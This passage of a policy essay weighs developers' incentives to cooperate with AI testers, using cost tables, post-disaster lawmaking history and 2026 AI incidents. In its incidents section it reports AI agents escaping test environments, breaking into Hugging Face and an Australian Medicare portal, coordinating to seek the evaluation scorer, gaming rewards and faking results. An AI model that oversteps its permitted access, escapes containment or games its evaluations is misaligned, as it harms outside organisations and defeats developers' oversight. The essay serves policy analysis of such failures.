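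Cooperation could also protect a developer after a disaster. If a congressional committee asks what the company knew, the company can show that it gave the testers full access and fixed the problems they found. If the testers' files contain a warning that the company ignored, the committee will probably focus its hearings on that warning. This gives the company a strong reason to act on a finding once the testers have written it down, but also a reason to keep them from finding anything.

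### What a precaution is worth

Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that one of five developers causes a disaster. One of them can take a precaution that lowers the chance to 2 per cent. Legislation follows half of all disasters and costs each firm $4 billion. The precaution is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $4 billion, or $20 million a year, to the firm that takes it. It saves each of the other four the same amount, so it is worth $100 million a year to the industry.

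If the precaution is giving testers full access to four models a year, it costs $80 million, at the earlier figure of $20 million a model. The industry would gain from it, but the firm paying for it would lose $60 million. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Worth to the firm | Worth to all five |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $20 million | $100 million |
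| Legislation follows one disaster in ten | $4 million | $20 million |
| The firm taking the precaution has only $1 billion to lose | $5 million | $85 million |
| The law exempts the firm that took the precaution | $60 million | $140 million |
| The firm that causes a disaster also pays $10 billion in damages | $120 million | $200 million |

In the last case, avoided damages account for $100 million of the firm's $120 million, because the precaution makes the firm less likely to cause a disaster itself. Full access pays for itself only in that case. The fear of being sued or losing customers may therefore do more for safety than the fear of a law that applies to everyone. An exemption also helps a great deal, but developers could rely on it only if Congress wrote it before the disaster.

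These figures depend on the guess that half of disasters lead to legislation. The risk reduction is just as uncertain, because nobody can measure whether testing lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 2 per cent or only to 2.9 per cent.

### Why the threat is a poor substitute for a smaller one

A law passed after a disaster comes too late for the victims, so the threat of one works properly only if it never has to be carried out. A fine for withholding a model from testers, by contrast, can correct a developer's behaviour several times a year. Managers may also discount the threat of a law heavily. If the chance of a disaster is 3 per cent a year, a manager who stays for three years has about a 91 per cent chance of leaving before one happens, and the precaution raises that only to 94 per cent.

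Rules made after a disaster also burden careful firms. The elixir's maker paid a small fine under the old rules, but after 1938 every company with a new drug had to submit its evidence to the FDA. When BP's well blew out in 2010, its competitors had to stop deep-water drilling too.

A start-up that will run out of money within a year unless its next model succeeds won't spend much to avoid a law that might arrive in three years. The threat of a law is also weak for a company that expects to first build a system so far ahead of its competitors' that later rules would hardly hurt it or would even protect its lead. If a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will either fail or gain such a lead before the law matters, the precaution is worth only $8 million to it instead of $20 million.

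Congress may also pass a poor law. Coglianese and Carrigan argue in *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012) that politicians blame regulation before they know the facts and use disasters to promote projects they already favoured. They also argue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, that a risky activity can end in disaster even when the rules work as intended. A law can address a different problem from the one that prompted it. Thalidomide was unsafe, but in 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work. Hooper and Henderson argue in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024) that the lessons drawn from the episode led the FDA to obstruct useful drugs for decades. Defenders of the law can answer that patients also suffer when they take a drug that does nothing.

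A badly designed law might frighten developers as much as a good one, so the risk of bad design matters more for the public than for the threat's effect on companies. *Policy Shock* proposes permanent expert bodies to investigate crises and recommend reforms. For AI, such a body could also establish which developers had followed the testers' advice, which would help Congress treat those developers differently from the rest.

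### The case for early, moderate rules

Developers that take the threat seriously can also respond by accepting moderate rules now. In the example, a 3 per cent yearly chance of disaster means a 1.5 per cent yearly chance of the harsh law. Over ten years, the chance of the harsh law is about 14 per cent, and its expected cost to each firm is roughly $560 million before discounting. If an early law cut the yearly chance of disaster to 1 per cent, that expected cost would fall to about $195 million. Each firm should then accept the early law if complying costs less than about $365 million over the decade. The early law would bind all five firms, so none could leave the precautions to the others.

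The drug industry had a similar choice in 1933. Cavers thought important parts of the affected industries would have supported a considerably milder bill, but they spent five years fighting the one that was introduced and ended up with approval before sale. Accepting the original bill might not have spared them stricter regulation, however. It wouldn't necessarily have kept the elixir off the market, and Congress tightened even the stronger 1938 law after the next disaster.

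Firms may also want early rules because they could make later regulation milder, even if they don't improve safety. For example, a weak law might leave the yearly chance of disaster at 3 per cent but lead Congress to pass a milder law after a disaster, costing each firm $2 billion instead of $4 billion. Each firm would then save about $280 million over the decade, nearly as much as it would gain from a law that prevented two-thirds of disasters.

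## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about post-disaster legislation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, got into the systems of several organisations, and the companies running the agents admitted it. These incidents were a mild version of the kind of disaster that might prompt Congress to legislate. They caused no mass harm, so they can show only how a serious public scare affects legislation.

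### The break-ins

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. The models ran as agents without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they took a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research network.

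An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company thinks the current version of that system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

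OpenAI let in outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for information about the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says the real scorer was simpler than the agents assumed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

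The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removal. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Government testers who have access but no power to block a release have the same worry, because they need the developer's goodwill to test its next model.

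OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected three real organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends).

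On 4 August UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, for which testers had deliberately given the model access.

The Australian incident was smaller. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on health spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* ("Australia will tighten oversight of AI in response to an incident linked to OpenAI"). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox. Sam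 Altman had met the deputy prime minister a week earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays within the Australian government as well.

### What followed

The table lists the main events up to early December and how closely each seems to be connected with the incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 23 to 30 July | Anthropic stops its cyber tests, reviews old ones and discloses three incidents | Direct |
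| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and tightens its security | Direct, although OpenAI also cites the abilities of its next model |
| August | Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training and asks outside testers to follow new practices | Direct |
| 10 and 11 September | News breaks that senators from both parties are questioning OpenAI | Direct |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Possible |
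| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Unclear |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry into the industry | Reportedly under way before OpenAI's disclosure |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia's parliament they would welcome compulsory incident reporting | Direct |
| 10 November | Australia promises a regulator and compulsory reporting | Direct, but an AI law was probably planned already |
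| 10 November | Two members of the House introduce the American AI Security Act | Known only to have come later |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct |
| November | A federal watchdog publishes tests of four chatbots, and a senator plans hearings | Separate |

The companies' own changes have the best-documented link to the incidents. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause in training.

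Some of the work that Anthropic described after the incidents was not a response to them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April. In the same period, it began a security drive that took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. It did all this before it knew about the incidents.

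The incidents also interrupted outside testing. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices. Under these practices, testers should normally work without an internet connection, check beforehand whether the model can escape, and monitor each run as it happens. These are sensible precautions, and the tests have resumed. But a worse incident could give a developer a respectable reason to keep testers out, particularly if it happened during a government test.

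Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that other senators separately demanded information. Hawley had introduced his testing bill almost a year earlier, so the attack gave new material to an existing campaign. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

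The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry shows why timing alone does not establish cause. An official confirmed the inquiry ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but Axios reported that it had begun before the disclosure.

### Australia's promise and California's lawsuit

Australia has gone furthest towards a new law. The government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties. It also said it would put an AI bill to parliament in 2027. Companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, as American pilots can.

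Australia's promise to make AI incident reporting mandatory is less firm than the headlines suggest. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) repeats the government's message in its title, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) only asks the government to "consider" compulsory reporting. The government didn't publish the review's findings. An AI law was probably coming anyway, since The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had already reported on 25 September that new laws were expected from 2027. The incident most likely changed what the bill will contain and how easily the government can defend it.

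California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's existing unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than waiting for a new law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public. The two totals may rest on different definitions, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, an official with legal powers learned of about three times as many cases as the public did.

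OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published. Bonta had used some of OpenAI's own publications against it, and other developers may decide to publish less.

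The civil penalties alone would be a minor expense for OpenAI. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. That would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though it might count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state is also asking the judge to take away profits from the alleged misconduct and order changes to OpenAI's practices, which could cost far more. California is suing even though its finances depend heavily on the industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

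### Whether developers behaved as if they feared a law

OpenAI said its response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer was therefore willing to shelve a release over a test result without a government order.

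Fear of future legislation could explain both these decisions and the public statements that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report incidents, and Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing development across the industry. But a reporting duty is a small burden and would bind their competitors too, so welcoming it doesn't prove they fear anything stricter.

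The other explanations are at least as good:

- **Liability.** OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and existing law already exposed it to lawsuits and investigations. California was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic by September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.
- **Customers.** Few businesses would give an agent access to their networks if it might attack someone. OpenAI stressed that in a later test its public safeguards reduced such behaviour more than a hundredfold. Anthropic ended its disclosure with a list of ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's.
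- **Investors.** Anthropic listed its shares less than four months after its disclosure. A break-in that came to light during the sale would have been much more damaging than one it had already reported.
- **Staff.** Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development.
- **Sincere concern.** In February, with no public incident to answer for, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

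All of these motives predict a pause, so the pauses don't help distinguish between them. Conduct that legislators were unlikely to see is more revealing. Anthropic's work in February and April fits concern about safety or security better than fear of a law. OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia doesn't suggest a company anxious to impress that country's legislators, though a company hoping nobody would notice might have done the same. On balance, the incidents give little support to the idea that the prospect of legislation guided developers' behaviour, but they do show that developers respond to an actual failure, at least for some weeks.

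How well they responded is less certain. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours.

### What kind of event would bring a federal law

Congress had passed no binding law on frontier models by early December. This is limited evidence that the incidents will not lead to one, because only one of the four post-disaster laws discussed earlier, the 1962 drug law, passed within five months of the disaster becoming news.

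Suppose that in July an observer saw a 50 per cent chance that a serious incident without victims would be enough to produce a federal law, and a 50 per cent chance that it would take a disaster with many victims. Even if an incident were enough, Congress might have had only a 20 per cent chance of finishing a law by December. An observer who saw no law by then should lower the probability that an incident is enough to about 44 per cent.

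The size of an AI incident may affect legislation less than who is harmed and whether existing law covers it. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach minor, yet it led to a firmer promise of legislation than the much larger attack on Hugging Face has in Washington. The Medicare breach harmed the government itself, and the HeadTopics report says the agent broke no current law, which gave ministers an obvious gap to fill. The police, however, had said only that they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The difference may also have arisen because Australia has no president who might veto the bill, and because the companies it would regulate are mostly American.

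Many AI disasters would lack a clear culprit, but OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July. A federal law therefore seems most likely after an event that has identifiable victims, is obviously linked to one company's model and exposes a gap that a pending bill would fill. The pending bills fit the Hugging Face attack poorly, since the NSA review in the American AI Security Act happens before a model's release and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

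Senator Maggie Hassan wants Congress to act before a disaster. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The office didn't need the developers' permission to test their public products. Within 12 hours all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI said the office had used an older version of ChatGPT. Hassan plans hearings in the new Congress and calls a major attack planned with AI "a question of when – not if". Her approach resembles the FDA's exhibition of harmful products in the 1930s.

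Repeated small incidents could make legislation less likely by making people pay less attention to each one. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Another case will be less newsworthy, and Pusateri's point that every major developer has this problem makes each case look more ordinary, so legislators are unlikely to hold a hearing on every escape.

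The incidents could also help legislators draft a law quickly after a disaster, because each one leaves behind reports, sworn answers and officials who understand the subject. Attention lasted longer than it did after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and California sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure. But new revelations kept arriving, including the Medicare breach in September, and an election campaign was under way. The order of events can't show which of these kept attention on the subject.

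On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the July attack called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. If so, Congress may not get a series of small incidents to learn from. Neither this warning nor Hassan's includes an estimate of how likely a federal law is.

Either effect would change the earlier example, in which half of all disasters led to legislation and a precaution was worth $20 million a year to the developer taking it. If small incidents prepared Congress to act and the share rose to 70 per cent, the precaution would be worth $28 million. If they made Congress less attentive and the share fell to 40 per cent, it would be worth $16 million. Neither figure would justify the cost of full access.

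## Linking sanctions to test findings

Congress may never pass a law on frontier models, but American officials can already restrict a developer's exports or stop buying from it. Those sanctions support testing only if developers can see what triggers them. Suppose the government temporarily shuts down one in ten new models, costing the developer $360 million each time. If developers can't tell why officials choose a model, each expects to lose $36 million per model whatever it does, so it has no reason to spend money to satisfy testers. Suppose instead that officials shut down a model only if its developer ignored a serious weakness that testers reported. If ignoring the report brings a 30 per cent chance of a shutdown and repairing the weakness brings none, the developer saves money by making any repair that costs less than $108 million.

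### CAISI's influence and UK AISI's

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order of June 2026, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision. The order resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. CAISI also played only a small part in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6.

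Nobody outside the government knows what CAISI found. Its testers may have missed the jailbreak, or found it and thought it minor. CAISI was more involved once the order was in force, when Chris Fall, then its head, held technical meetings with Anthropic and his staff tested the new filters. CAISI may therefore have played a larger part in lifting the order than in imposing it.

In the same month, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw this as an attempt to gain more control over testing. A White House security memo on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI. OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve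 CAISI's power. Without published assessments, developers can't compare CAISI's findings on a restricted model with its findings on an unrestricted one, so they can't work out for themselves what triggers a restriction.

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding, by Transformer's count. The Associated Press put it at eight times, probably because it left out a government loan. UK AISI's findings also reach decision-makers more easily. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

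If UK AISI found a serious weakness, Leung could tell the prime minister directly, but the prime minister has no AI law to use against the developer. Kelly reported that in September the institute faced losing access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its influence within the British government couldn't protect that access. The institute gets weaknesses fixed mainly because its testers are good at finding them and developers want to fix them.

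More money could also make CAISI better at finding weaknesses. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it permanent legal standing and raise its yearly funding to $20 million. But the bill would mostly let CAISI continue its present work with more stability, and nobody is currently required to act on its findings.

### The case for and against government by threat

A warning letter is a threat, but few people object when an inspector explains a rule and the penalty for breaking it. People object when officials threaten action that no rule provides for, or use a power meant for one purpose to get something else.

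In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends threats as a substitute for law when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, for example just after a new technology is invented. He thinks they are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Frontier AI fits his conditions well. A rule Congress wrote today might rest on a mistaken idea of what models can do and stay in force for years, whereas Commerce narrowed its June order after two weeks and withdrew it four days later.

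Brito (2014) replies that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid the reviews that slow down formal rulemaking. Besides causing delay, those reviews usually require an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, answer objections and defend its reasons in court. If a company simply gives in to a threat, a judge has nothing to review. Wu's argument also weakens with time, because a government that has tested frontier models for several years should know enough to write down at least some of its demands.

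Informal pressure also makes unequal treatment easier to hide. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to replace this pressure with a federal law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record better supports the claim that the criteria are unspecified than the claim that the administration regularly prevents releases.

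The secrecy of the White House testing framework adds to the problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and doesn't clearly define that phrase. Much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A small developer therefore can't tell when the framework would apply to it. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the public can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good.

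Officials can keep the test tasks secret and still publish what happens to a developer whose model can complete them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy about the hacking benchmarks may be unavoidable. The Next Web notes that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, however. The White House could therefore release the framework itself now.

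### What NRA v. Vullo would reach

The First Amendment limits the threats officials can make. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. She had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

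The ruling should therefore cover an official who threatens a developer with an export order because the developer criticised the president, or who tells a cloud provider to drop the developer for that reason. A real weakness in the model wouldn't excuse the threat. New York had found real violations of insurance law, and the Court said Vullo could pursue them but could not use them to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy.

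The ruling probably doesn't cover an official who threatens an export order unless a developer repairs a safeguard, because that threat is about what a product does. It also doesn't require officials to publish criteria, show their evidence or treat developers alike. A developer that wants any of these would have to rely on its right to due process or on the statute that authorizes the sanction. The ruling can't help CAISI publish its assessments either, since the government may decide what its own offices say.

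Mixed motives are harder to judge. One court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while another found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term. The extent to which a model's answers count as speech is also unsettled. Officials could more easily defend pressure to stop a model from planning attacks on power stations than pressure to change its answers about an election.

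### Measures that stop short of a veto

A government can attach consequences to a finding without being able to block a release. The mildest measure is to require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing. The developer would state that it had repaired the weakness, would repair it by a given date, or rejected the finding for stated reasons, and a named executive would sign the answer. The developer could still release the model, but its answer would be on file if the weakness later hurt someone. Since a company could give only vague assurances, the answer should include test results.

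Testers could also retest the model at the developer's expense. The fee would be small compared with the cost of a launch, so the developer would mind the delay more. If the developer had to wait for the results however long they took, the testers would have a veto in practice. A right to retest therefore needs a deadline after which the developer may release the model.

If a weakness remains unfixed, the testing body could refer the finding to the officials who control purchasing or exports. Published criteria might require that a second team has reproduced the weakness, that it lets the model give more help with a serious crime than models already on sale, and that the developer has missed a deadline for fixing it. The officials would have to decide by a set date and give reasons, but they could decide to do nothing.

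All of this depends on honest answers. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knew the statement was false. A civil penalty that also covered misleading answers would be easier to impose.

### Three proposals and where each becomes a veto

Two developers and ARI have published detailed plans for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation once CAISI has the staff and expertise. Anthropic (2026) sets out duties for developers and enforcement options for legislators to choose from. ARI would have a regulator set minimum safety standards and raise them over time.

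| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency | Government examiners, perhaps later joined by accredited private ones |
| Consequence of avoiding evaluation | "Enforceable consequences" that OpenAI doesn't specify, and exclusion from government use | Fines that rise with repetition and global revenue, and possibly a ban on releasing further models | Penalties that Congress would set |
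| Consequence of a bad finding | The developer publishes the finding and its response | Possibly fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | Penalties for falling below the standards, a halt during some disputes, and emergency orders |
| Where it becomes a veto | Nowhere | When a finding of serious remaining risk leads to a ban | When a dispute over a repair halts a release, or an emergency order does |

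Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline. In a critique that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. The plan would also bar government use of unevaluated models, but apparently not of models that CAISI had evaluated and found dangerous. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called in September for mandatory rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but not for a government power to block a release.

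Anthropic lists four violations that could lead to a ban. Three concern the evaluation: it is missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. A ban on any of these grounds penalizes inadequate testing, and the developer can end it by arranging a proper evaluation. The fourth is a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, and a ban on that ground is a veto.

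Anthropic also suggests that legislators could limit the agency by making it go to court for every remedy and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second restriction, a CAISI finding could support action only if the law accepted CAISI as the independent evaluator.

ARI's emergency orders would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. An order would then stay in force while the court considered it, up to a fixed limit, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI attaches no such conditions to disputes over repairs. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they agreed, which could make this rule a broader veto than the emergency orders.

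### One finding, step by step

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model 20 business days before its planned release. On day 8, the testers find the weakness from the earlier example, a trick prompt that makes the model plan an attack on a water company. The table shows one way to handle this without a veto. Its deadlines are illustrative and count business days from delivery.

| By day | Who acts | What happens | Evidence | Reply or appeal |
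|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CAISI | Sends a written finding | Transcripts, and a second team's success in 8 of 10 attempts | The developer can correct errors |
| 15 | A named executive at the developer | Answers the finding | The developer's own test results | A court decides on any penalty for a false answer |
| 20 | CAISI, at the developer's expense | Retests the version meant for release | The same attack and variations on it | The developer can add an outside evaluator's opinion to the file |
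| 21 | The developer | Decides whether to release the model | The whole file | None needed |
| 23 | CAISI | Refers the case if the developer has released the model unrepaired | The file, checked against published criteria | The developer has five days to reply |
| 33 | Purchasing and export officials | Decide whether to act, with written reasons | The referral and the reply | A court can review the decision |

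If the repair passes the retest, CAISI closes the case and keeps the record. If the developer releases the model unrepaired, the public can use it for about 12 business days before any sanction begins. Officials could avoid this gap by acting before day 21, but an export order then might well stop the whole release, since in June Anthropic had to withdraw its models from everyone.

The sanction should fit the finding. Purchasing officials could suspend new orders for only the affected model, and export officials could require licences only for customers in the countries that worry them. Each measure would end when a repair passed a retest. These measures would not help much once a developer had published a model's weights. For such models, Congress might prefer an emergency power like the one ARI proposes.

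An appeal does little good if the dispute ends before a judge rules, as happened in June. ARI's 72-hour rule could solve this for export measures too, because officials would have to go to court to keep a restriction in force. Extending the rule this way would take an act of Congress, as would new civil penalties. Without waiting for Congress, CAISI could write the deadlines for answers and retests into its agreements, if developers accepted them, and the Commerce Department could publish criteria for referring a case to its own export officials.

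### Whether developers would disclose less

The sequence gives developers less reason to hide weaknesses than an immediate sanction would, because a finding alone never leads to a referral. ARI proposes a similar protection, under which a regulator could not penalise a developer just for disclosing something truthfully.

Suppose a developer knows about a weakness that would cost $50 million to repair, and the sanction for hiding it is $200 million. If the developer tells the testers and makes the repair, it pays $50 million. If it keeps quiet and the weakness comes out after release, it pays $250 million for the repair and the sanction. Keeping quiet is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. If the testers had asked the developer to list the weaknesses it knew of, an additional $100 million penalty for a false answer would lower that threshold to about 14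 per cent.

A developer will still hide a weakness if it is confident that nobody will find it. Whistleblower protection, which all three proposals include, would make the developer less confident, because several engineers usually know about a serious weakness and could report it.

A developer has the strongest incentive to hide a weakness when nobody knows how to fix it. If it disclosed the weakness, it would have to hold the model back or accept a referral. The criteria could add a third option by treating a release limited to vetted customers as an adequate response while the developer's engineers worked on the problem. Anthropic released an early version of Mythos this way in April, without an order. A limited release would still cost a developer most of its sales for a time, so some developers would risk saying nothing.
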